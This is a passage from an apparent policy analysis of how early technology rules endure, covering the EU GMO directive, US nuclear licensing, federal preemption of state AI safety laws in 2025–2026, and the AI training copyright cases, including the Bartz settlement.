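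A French farmers' union and eight other groups argued in court that the exemption should not cover the newer methods. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* of July 2018 (Case C-528/16). The judges found that mutagenesis alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally, so its products are GMOs unless the exemption applies. Exemptions from a general duty must be interpreted strictly, and the word "mutagenesis" did not make clear which techniques legislators had meant. The judges therefore turned to the directive's preamble, which limits the exemption to techniques with "a long safety record". The newer methods, mostly developed since 2001, had no such record, and the judges thought they might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene.

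Plants bred with radiation therefore stayed exempt, while a plant with a single edited gene needed full authorisation. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish scientist who had grown a gene-edited cabbage, said it was the same plant as the day before but was now a GMO. EU Law Analysis (2018) reports that other scientists called the ruling "absurd" and "catastrophic". The ruling also made it hard for new techniques to build a safety record, because a technique gains one through use, and the directive made use slow and expensive. The court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had recommended reading the exemption to include new techniques. As with *Zeran*, judges chose between plausible readings of an unclear text, and legislators then struggled to change the result.

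They had difficulty partly because European governments were already deadlocked over GMOs. The governments need a qualified majority to approve or reject a crop, normally 55% of the countries with 65% of the EU's population. Dąbrowska-Kłosińska (2022), in *EU Regulation of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)*, found that they repeatedly failed to reach one. A 2015 reform allowed each country to ban GM crops on its own land, in the hope that opponents would stop blocking approvals for everyone else. But opponents could still vote on EU approvals, and the deadlock continued. By 2022 the EU allowed farmers to grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and nearly all of it grew in Spain.

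According to the European Commission, national governments asked for a study of the new techniques in 2019. The Commission published the study in 2021 and proposed a law in 2023. In the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote, six countries opposed the law in April 2026 and three abstained. The EU adopted it on 17 June. Plants with limited genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional plants after a check. More complex edited plants stay under the GMO rules. The new system applies from 17 July 2028, a week short of ten years after the ruling, and the 2001 rules remain in force until then. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform does not cover edited farm animals or microorganisms.

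The directive's defenders include organic producers, who rely on labelling to keep GMOs out of their crops, and governments whose voters distrust GM food. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports two lawsuits by such defenders, one from the Slovak government and one from a group that includes an organic plant-breeding association. SAFE (2026), a consumer group, supports Slovakia and says its case relies on the 2018 ruling that gene-edited plants are GMOs. The ruling alone is a weak argument, because the judges were interpreting a directive that legislators are free to replace. Slovakia would have a stronger case if the EU's treaties required the precaution, but in 2018 the judges found it unnecessary to decide whether they did.

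England inherited the 2018 ruling when the United Kingdom left the EU, but fewer veto players could block reform there, and Parliament relaxed the rules for gene-edited plants in 2023, three years before the EU did. Courts can still interfere with a quick reform. GMWatch's *Review 606* reports that in June 2026 the High Court found the British government's decision to drop compulsory labelling and traceability irrational and unlawful.

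Burns (2012) had already described EU biotechnology policy as "locked into a sub-optimal path". In Burns's account, a fairly small early decision mattered more than a later shock from outside. This is a useful contrast with thalidomide, because people notice a scandal as it happens but may not recognise the importance of an early definition or voting rule until much later.

### Nuclear licensing and the cost of reactors

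America's earliest rules for nuclear power were fairly lenient, though Winter and Bullock, like many in America, cite it as a technology ruined by strict rules. In 1954 Congress opened the industry to private companies and made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting and regulating it. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a separate licence to run it, which gave opponents two chances to object. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents. It intended the cap to last ten years but has since extended it to 2065.

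Regulators began to tighten the safety rules in the late 1960s, often while companies were still building reactors, so workers had to redo finished parts. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that this "regulatory ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. International comparisons also suggest that costs did not have to rise. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that construction costs had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors.

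A 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, led by Philip Eash-Gates, gives regulation a smaller role in the rising cost of building US nuclear plants. It found that most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering work and on-site supervision. Safety rules were one of several causes, which also included workers getting less done per hour.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the accounts record what engineers earned but often not why their work was necessary. Paying an engineer to redesign a pipe counts as an indirect cost whether a rule has changed or a contractor has made a mistake, so it is hard to put a reliable percentage on regulation's share. That share was probably large, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled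 every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and many of those cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, introduced a single licence to build and run a reactor, so that companies would know the requirements before they started. The first two reactors completed with such a licence, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, still cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late, so the earlier two-step procedure can't have been the only problem. Strict rules may still have contributed indirectly, since American companies had built so few reactors for decades that they had lost much of their experience.

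Regulators changed nuclear rules constantly, so the rules did not freeze in the way critics of early rules usually fear. Companies suffered partly because they could not predict the next change. For most of the history of nuclear regulation, nearly all the changes made the rules stricter. President Trump tried to reverse this in May 2025 by ordering the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months.

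### Whether early strictness is the greater danger

The policy analyst Adam Thierer thinks governments should worry more about early strict rules than early lax ones. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to show that it causes serious harm. He thinks lawmakers who act on imagined worst cases will prevent benefits that nobody can yet describe. He would deal with most harms after they occur, through lawsuits, consumer protection law and people's ability to adapt.

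The victims of a strict rule are harder to see than those of a lax one. Newspapers can print photographs of children injured by a drug, but patients never find out about a better drug that a rule kept someone from inventing. Voters will therefore demand corrections to lax rules sooner than to strict ones. The contrast between the drug law and the GMO directive supports this, since Congress acted within three months of the thalidomide story, while the EU will have taken ten years to undo a court ruling.

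The Warsaw cap is evidence on the other side. Its victims were visible after every crash, but each crash left a new and fairly small group of bereaved families, while the airlines and insurers remained from year to year. A lax rule can last a long time if the harm comes in separate incidents and the businesses the rule protects are permanent and organised.

Thierer's critics also reply that having no rule is itself a choice, and that somebody benefits from it. For example, CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes how, without clear law on liability for faulty software, private contracts and out-of-court settlements came to govern many disputes. Because companies write the licence terms that users must accept, the gap in public law mostly favoured the companies, which gave them an interest in keeping it.

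Thierer's preferred remedies include lawsuits after the fact, but these can't discipline an industry if an early law has already capped or abolished its liability, as the Warsaw Convention and Section 230 did to different degrees. Someone who accepts Thierer's argument for waiting therefore has a reason to oppose early immunities as well as early bans. Thierer does accept precaution where a harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, so much of the disagreement over advanced AI is about whether it could cause that kind of harm.

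### What the four histories have in common

| Early rule | Who gained | How long it stood | What changed or kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw cap, in force 1933 | Airlines and insurers | 33 years to the higher US limit, 70 to replacement | A US threat to leave, then airlines' own agreements |
| US drug law of 1938 | Drug companies | 24 years | A scandal, with a bill already waiting |
| EU GMO directive of 2001 | Organic producers, governments opposed to GM crops | 27 years for many edited plants, still in force for other GMOs | Split votes and a court ruling kept it; a new law replaces part of it in 2028 |
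| Two-step US reactor licensing, 1954 | Opponents, who could object twice | 35 years | The regulator offered a single licence |

Even the rule that gave way quickly had lasted 24 years. Congress changed it soon after the newspaper story in July 1962, but almost three years after Kefauver's first hearings.

In three of the four cases, change came sooner when somebody could act without the agreement of those blocking it. The United States could leave the Warsaw Convention, England no longer needed other European governments' votes, and the nuclear regulator could rewrite its own procedure. The drug law is the exception, because the scandal changed its opponents' minds.

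Four cases are too few to show how often early rules last. All four lasted more than 20 years, but even if they were a random sample of early rules for new technologies, the true share that last that long could, at the 95% confidence level, be as low as 40%. They weren't chosen at random, so they also share the bias towards survivors that Patashnik described.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict safety guidelines for early genetic engineering experiments, which combined DNA from different species in the laboratory. The agency began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work. It could do this without new legislation because the guidelines were its own.

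## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Early rules for other technologies often changed once somebody could act without the agreement of the people blocking reform. For AI in the United States, a state is most likely to be able to do this. Since 2025 the White House and several members of Congress have tried to limit what states can do, and Carson thinks these limits would create a new meta-law. Congress had passed none of their proposals by early December 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating the idea on a panel on 2 December.

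### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Courts recognise three ways in which a federal statute can displace a state's law.

Express preemption is the simplest kind. Congress writes into the statute which state laws it displaces, and courts interpret the wording. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a federal law that stops states from adding to the federal "requirements" for medical devices. A catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery, and he sued the manufacturer under New York law. The Supreme Court held that a duty enforced by a jury is also a requirement, so the statute barred his lawsuit. A clause that appears to restrict only legislatures can therefore also restrict courts.

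Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause, because courts infer it from pervasive federal regulation. Nuclear safety is the usual example. In 1983 the Supreme Court said that only the federal government could regulate the radiation hazards of reactors, though it let California refuse new reactors on economic grounds. Federal AI regulation is currently far too limited to support this argument, but a federal licensing system for advanced models might change that.

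Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve. Obstruction is hard to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag argued that Honda should have fitted one. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints for a few years. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the lawsuit would interfere with that plan, even though the statute said that meeting federal standards did not excuse a company from ordinary liability. Some ordinary lawsuits could therefore fail even if a federal AI bill promises to preserve them.

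A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious AI incident. If the rule is a floor, New York can require a report within 72 hours. If it is a ceiling, New York has to accept 15 days, even if its legislators have good evidence that this is too long.

### A ceiling with no standard under it

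Congress can also forbid state rules on a subject without writing any of its own, which Carson warned against. Federal courts can't fill the resulting gap, because they have no federal duty to enforce. Only Congress, or an agency it has authorized, can add the missing rules.

Federal preemption left a gap in the regulation of American health insurance. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) set detailed rules for pensions and very few for health coverage, but it displaced nearly all state laws that "relate to" employers' benefit plans, including health plans. Juan Davila said that his plan had refused to pay for the arthritis drug his doctor prescribed, and that the cheaper one he took instead caused severe internal bleeding. In *Aetna v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously held that ERISA barred his claim under Texas law. Under ERISA, he could have recovered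 little more than the price of the drug. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the ruling but urged Congress to fix what she called a "regulatory vacuum".

In 2001 the House and Senate had each passed a bill to let such patients sue, but they never agreed on a single text. Congress added some federal standards for health plans in the 1990s and many more in 2010, 36 years after the original law. Patients like Davila still generally cannot sue under state law for their injuries. This is better evidence for Carson's argument than Section 230 is, because preemption itself created the gap and both chambers voted to close it.

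A gap can also close faster. In January 2004, shortly after Georgia and other states had passed laws against predatory loans, the federal regulator of national banks declared that most state mortgage-lending laws did not apply to those banks. Congress narrowed the regulator's power to do this six years later, in 2010, but it took a worldwide financial crisis to bring about the change.

### The failed bans of 2025

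The first serious attempt at AI preemption would have deliberately left a gap in regulation. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a large budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. The clause had exceptions, including for laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it set no federal safety standard. Because it was in a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

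Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban on state AI laws as a condition for receiving federal money, to satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, where state law protects musicians against AI imitation, then negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions. She abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

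The ban came closer to passing than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed and he was certain to lose. In *Voters want rules for AI* (2026), the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan recalls the ban as a near-disaster. Her account is partisan but fair, since the ban had passed one chamber and Republicans had come close to a compromise in the other. It would have lasted until 2035, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double about 33 times at METR's latest rate. It would also have been harder to repeal than to pass, because an ordinary repeal bill would face a filibuster.

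That autumn Republican leaders tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. They never settled on a public text, so it is unclear how long this version would have lasted or which state laws it would have spared. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that the ban would not be in the bill. Many Republican governors and state legislators had opposed it.

### The executive order

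President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and other agencies to consider whether their existing powers let them override state rules. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) called California the state hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

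An executive order cannot repeal a state law. An agency's regulation can displace one if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject, but Congress has given no agency general authority over AI, so this route is narrow for now. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that has contested every federal preemption effort since the order, contends that no president or agency can repeal a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents but overstates the limits on agencies.

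The task force also has to persuade judges, and the order suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A California law on AI models sold in California looks fairly similar.

The Justice Department's best-known case is a lawsuit it joined in April 2026, brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department argued instead that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies guard against unequal results while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before any court had ruled on the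 argument. Colorado's governor and many businesses had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat already under way.

Elsewhere the order deterred states less than its supporters had hoped. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced models, later the same month. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. Illinois has since become the first state, according to Trahan, to require annual independent safety audits of leading developers. The order is also the easiest of the federal measures to undo, since a later president can revoke it in a day.

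### The proposals of 2026

On 20 March 2026, two days after Carson's testimony, the White House sent Congress a framework for a federal AI law. It asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI, and in particular to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. It set no end date for this override. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and would still control their own use of AI. The framework asked for new federal protections for children, but it opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and proposed few binding duties on the developers of the most advanced models. For catastrophic risks, it would therefore have left a gap like ERISA's, with state rules overridden and few federal rules to replace them.

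**The Great American AI Act.** In early June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a draft that combined preemption with federal duties. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) puts the rules for advanced models first and gives a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and its protections for whistleblowers. In exchange, the draft would bar states from regulating model development for three years.

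The sponsors distinguished between state laws they would "federalize" and laws they would preempt. In a Q&A, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in the first group, because federal law would contain similar duties that state attorneys general could enforce. The second group included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The difference is small for a state legislature, which could not strengthen a law in either group until the three years were over, even where the state could enforce the federal standard.

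Critics from several sides objected to the exchange. One critic, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, complained that it replaced a state floor with a federal ceiling. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for advanced AI so far but judged it harmful overall because it preempted so much.

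The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that preemption can take effect as soon as the president signs a bill, but the federal duties depended on testing methods and qualified assessors that did not exist yet and would take several years to develop. States could therefore lose their laws before a working federal standard replaced them. If the ban on state laws lasted three years, this gap might cover most of it. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force.

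In July, Obernolte, Trahan and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for companies that spend more on AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), states could not impose new duties on these developers for incident reporting, independent auditing or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. These limits on states appear to have no expiry date, unlike the ban in the June draft.

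The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time after a full one. These powers would let the government respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

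But the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, which would exempt more companies, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a dangerous model needed less than 10²⁶ operations to train, neither the Under Secretary nor a state could extend the bill's duties to a developer that had only trained smaller models. A state might argue that its own rule for smaller models was outside the banned areas, but its lawyers would have to win that argument.

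The narrower clause won over some sceptics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI audits, praised it in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though AVERI has reason to favour a bill that requires such audits. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

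The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have given AI companies a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. If injured people could sue over a breach, federal courts could gradually decide what the duty required as models changed, but a reluctant administration could leave the duty unused if only a regulator could enforce it. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the draft the most likely route to a law in 2026 but reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far it should go. By the end of September, Congress looked unlikely to act before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

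**The November outlines.** After Democrats won control of both chambers, the proposals moved towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports from the leading developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still writing the bill's text.

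Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on the same day. The bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses and let the government order specific corrections. It would also reportedly let states keep stronger laws, reversing the July bill's most controversial clause. Both proposals would still face a president who has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws.

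### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption point out that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. A company can't easily build a separate version for Vermont, so the strictest large state may in practice decide what everyone gets. People in Texas would then live under rules made by California legislators they can't vote out. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, made a related argument to a House committee in September 2025, citing Alexander Hamilton and James Madison on the period before the Constitution, when states obstructed each other's trade and Congress was too weak to stop them.

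The federal government also has expertise that states lack. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information, specialised laboratories and staff with security clearances. California might be able to afford some of this, but fifty separate testing offices would compete for the same few experts. This is a strong reason for a federal testing office but a weaker reason to ban state laws, because a state could require companies to pass the federal tests.

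Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must be preemptive because experience with earlier digital technologies showed that a patchwork of regulations is costly and confusing. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter of the FRONTIER Act, made much the same case for uniform rules.

Complying with many state laws burdens small companies most. If each state's law costs a developer $200,000 a year in legal work and paperwork, ten such laws cost $2 million. That is 20% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 million, but 0.02% for one that brings in $10 billion. Trahan's office complained that California's training-data law has no size threshold, so it also covers open-source developers. But the main state safety laws reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, so the argument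 about small companies is much weaker against the laws that preemption would affect most.

State rules can differ without conflicting. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, but a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Two state laws would conflict if one required developers to adjust a model's answers to avoid unequal results and the other prohibited the same adjustment. Such conflicts are possible, and courts could not easily resolve them without a federal rule. So far, though, most of the burden on developers comes from having to read and follow many similar laws.

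Trahan points out that California's safety law has been in force since January 2026 and that many leading AI companies are still based there. This shows that companies can tolerate a modest law, but they might not tolerate fifty stricter ones.

### The case for keeping the states

Opponents of preemption reply that states find out which rules work before Congress has to choose. The federal proposals support this argument because they build on state laws. California required safety plans and incident reports, Illinois added annual audits, and the FRONTIER Act would require all three nationally. If the ten-year ban on state AI laws had been enacted in July 2025, Obernolte and Trahan would have had far fewer state rules to draw on.

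*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills with European law and companies' own safety policies. It found that states had tried various approaches and that the strictest bills had failed, while more modest ones became law. State legislators have therefore been less reckless than supporters of preemption sometimes suggest.

State experiments have limits, however. If California's law makes a model safer, people in Ohio use the same safer model, so nobody can measure the law's effect by comparing the two states. Catastrophes are also rare enough that a useless safety law and an excellent one might have identical records for years. States can learn more from rules on how schools, employers and insurers use AI, because the effects stay mostly within the state. Rules on development mainly show what compliance costs and whether companies'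 reports are useful.

The June draft proposes a compromise in which the federal government regulates development and states regulate use. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which is sympathetic to national standards, doubts that the line between the two is clear. Suppose a state requires chatbots for teenagers not to encourage self-harm. A company could comply by adding a filter, which would make the law look like regulation of use, or by retraining the model, which would make it look like regulation of development. A company that disliked the law could argue in court that only retraining would work and that the state was therefore regulating development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that the draft could displace "several state laws" that place duties on developers.

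The other argument against preemption, Carson's, is that it makes mistakes harder to correct. If federal law doesn't limit what states can require, one large state can respond to a new danger while Congress is deadlocked, and its rule may protect people in other states too because developers sell the same model nationwide. This argument applies even if the current federal standard is excellent, because neither Congress nor its advisers know which risks will look most serious in three years.

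### Whether a patchwork can freeze

State laws can become hard to change too. The policies that Freitas-Groff tracked across a century were state policies, and most of them survived. California's 2020 privacy law is particularly rigid because voters passed it directly and legislators can amend it only in ways that further its purposes. If voters there passed an AI law with a similar clause, legislators could tighten it fairly easily but might need another statewide vote to loosen it.

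States also copy each other, which can make a shared rule harder to revise than a federal one. Nearly every state has adopted the same commercial code for sales of goods, mostly in versions from the 1950s and 1960s. In 2003 the code's drafters proposed a modernised text. No state adopted it, partly because none wanted to depart from the others, and the drafters withdrew it in 2011. AI safety laws could become hard to revise for the same reason. New York's governor has already negotiated changes to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law.

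A patchwork of state laws can also block federal reform. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by 2018 every state had one. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a single national rule, but Congress has never passed one, partly because supporters of the stricter state laws don't want to lose them. Supporters of a federal AI standard therefore have a reason to act before every state has its own AI law.

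A patchwork of state laws is much easier to tighten than to loosen, which is the bigger concern. Suppose that five large states matter to developers, and that each has a 5% chance per year of changing its rule. If all five start with lax rules, the chance that at least one tightens within ten years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If all five start with rules that are too strict, developers get relief only when every state has loosened its rule, and the chance of that within ten years is (1 − 0.95¹⁰)⁵, or about 1%. If Congress alone set the rule, with the same 5% chance per year of changing it, the chance of correcting either mistake within ten years would be about 40%.

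These figures are too extreme because real states influence each other. A rule that drove out businesses would lose support in several states at once, and Colorado delayed and then replaced its 2024 law within two years. But the asymmetry remains, and it explains why people who fear that lax rules will become fixed prefer a federal floor, while those who fear the same of strict rules prefer a ceiling. Congress can still override all the states, so a strict patchwork lasts only until Congress agrees on something better, which could take a long time.

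Car emissions law offers a model for compromise. Since 1967 federal law has barred states from setting their own emission rules for new cars, except that California can ask for permission to set stricter ones. Other states may copy California's rules but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets. A similar arrangement for AI would keep one route to stricter rules while limiting the number of different laws. But that route would depend on continued federal support. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's permissions, and California sued.

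### Who could tighten the rules afterwards

If a federal AI law proved too weak, how quickly it was fixed would depend on who still had the power to strengthen it. Most of the proposals would leave general laws on fraud or negligence in place, so the table covers only rules aimed at AI developers.

| Measure | Who could tighten the rules | When states could act |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | Congress | 2035 |
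| Defence-bill attempt, 2025 | Congress | Never settled |
| Executive order, December 2025 | States and Congress | At once, at the risk of a lawsuit or lost funds |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress, and existing agencies within their powers | No date |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Congress, and federal officials within the draft's limits | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Congress, and the Under Secretary within the bill's limits | No date in the three banned areas |
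| Senate draft, September 2026 | Congress, a federal regulator, and perhaps federal courts | No date reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | States, Congress and federal officials | At once |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | States (reportedly), Congress and federal officials | At once |

The ten-year ban and the White House framework are the worst of the proposals because they would have left nearly all new safety duties for advanced models to Congress. The expiry dates in the ban and the June draft help only if Congress does not postpone or remove them.

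The July FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. Its Under Secretary could write stricter requirements for safety plans in months, faster than most state legislatures could, since many meet for only part of the year. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints that official, so an administration that opposed stricter rules could choose someone who would not write them. If federal law set only a minimum standard, the California or New York legislature could still pass stricter rules.

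A floor would do much less for someone who mainly fears excessive strictness, because developers would still have to obey the strictest state even if federal officials relaxed the national minimum. Congress could instead reverse the July bill's threshold power by setting one national standard, letting an agency tighten or relax it, and returning power to the states if the agency missed its deadlines. This would not completely suit either side, but it would be more flexible than a pure floor or a pure ceiling. No proposal from 2025 or 2026 is known to have combined all three features.

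## Copyright rulings, settlements and licences for AI training

US states have almost no power to decide whether AI developers may train models on copyrighted books, songs and articles. A federal statute that took effect in 1978 displaced nearly all state copyright law. Congress has not yet added a rule about AI training, so federal judges are deciding the question under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Dozens of cases are under way. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new ones that month.

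An early ruling could last because later courts follow it. It could also last because it changes which uses of copyrighted work companies pay for, and courts sometimes treat such payments as evidence that companies ought to pay.

### The four factors

The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
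2. The nature of the original work. A novel gets more protection than a list of facts.
3. How much of the work the user copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, usually matter most. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in the 2015 Google Books case that Google could scan millions of books without permission to build a search tool. Google had copied every word, but the tool showed readers only short snippets, so it did not replace the books. AI developers rely heavily on this case. Copyright owners prefer a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph. The Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph, even though the two looked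 different.

A trial judge's fair use ruling decides the case for the parties, but no other judge has to follow it, even in the same courthouse. An appeals court's ruling binds every federal trial court in its region, and a Supreme Court ruling binds them all. Most of the AI rulings so far have come from trial judges.

### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two of those judges, both in San Francisco, ruled two days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. He held that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, and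 ordered a trial over them. The authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users, and Alsup said that such a claim would be a different case.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases. He was worried about "market dilution". A model trained on romance novels might help people produce so many new ones that human novelists sell fewer books, even if no new book copies an old one. The authors offered almost no evidence of this, and Chhabria wrote that his ruling meant only that they had "made the wrong arguments".

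Alsup had rejected the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create too many competing writers. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because no child can produce thousands of books. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) sides with Alsup and argues that competition is not infringement. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag takes a middle position in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), arguing that market dilution is a speculative harm to writers as a group, which a right belonging to one author is poorly suited to address.

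Neither ruling binds anyone but the parties, and in October 2026 lawyers were still citing both as trial decisions, with no ruling on appeal. Both judges found training transformative, but they disagreed about the harm that could matter most as models improve.

### What $1.5 billion bought

Alsup let the authors in *Bartz* sue on behalf of nearly everyone whose registered books were in the pirated library. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list had about 482,000 books, so if Anthropic lost, it faced damages of at least $360 million and in theory as much as $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

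The payment is about $3,100 per book before legal fees, and authors often share it with their publishers. In return, the copyright owners gave up their claims over what Anthropic had already done with the listed books. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained. The settlement does not license Anthropic to use the books in future, and owners can still sue if Claude reproduces their text.

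Because the case ended without an appeal, no higher court decided whether Alsup was right about training or piracy. Alsup had ruled for Anthropic on training and the settlement money was for piracy, so it is misleading for Mills to call the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. But publishers can still cite $3,000 a book when they negotiate licences, and other defendants know what a similar class action could cost. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have since sued the companies behind the Grok model, also alleging piracy.

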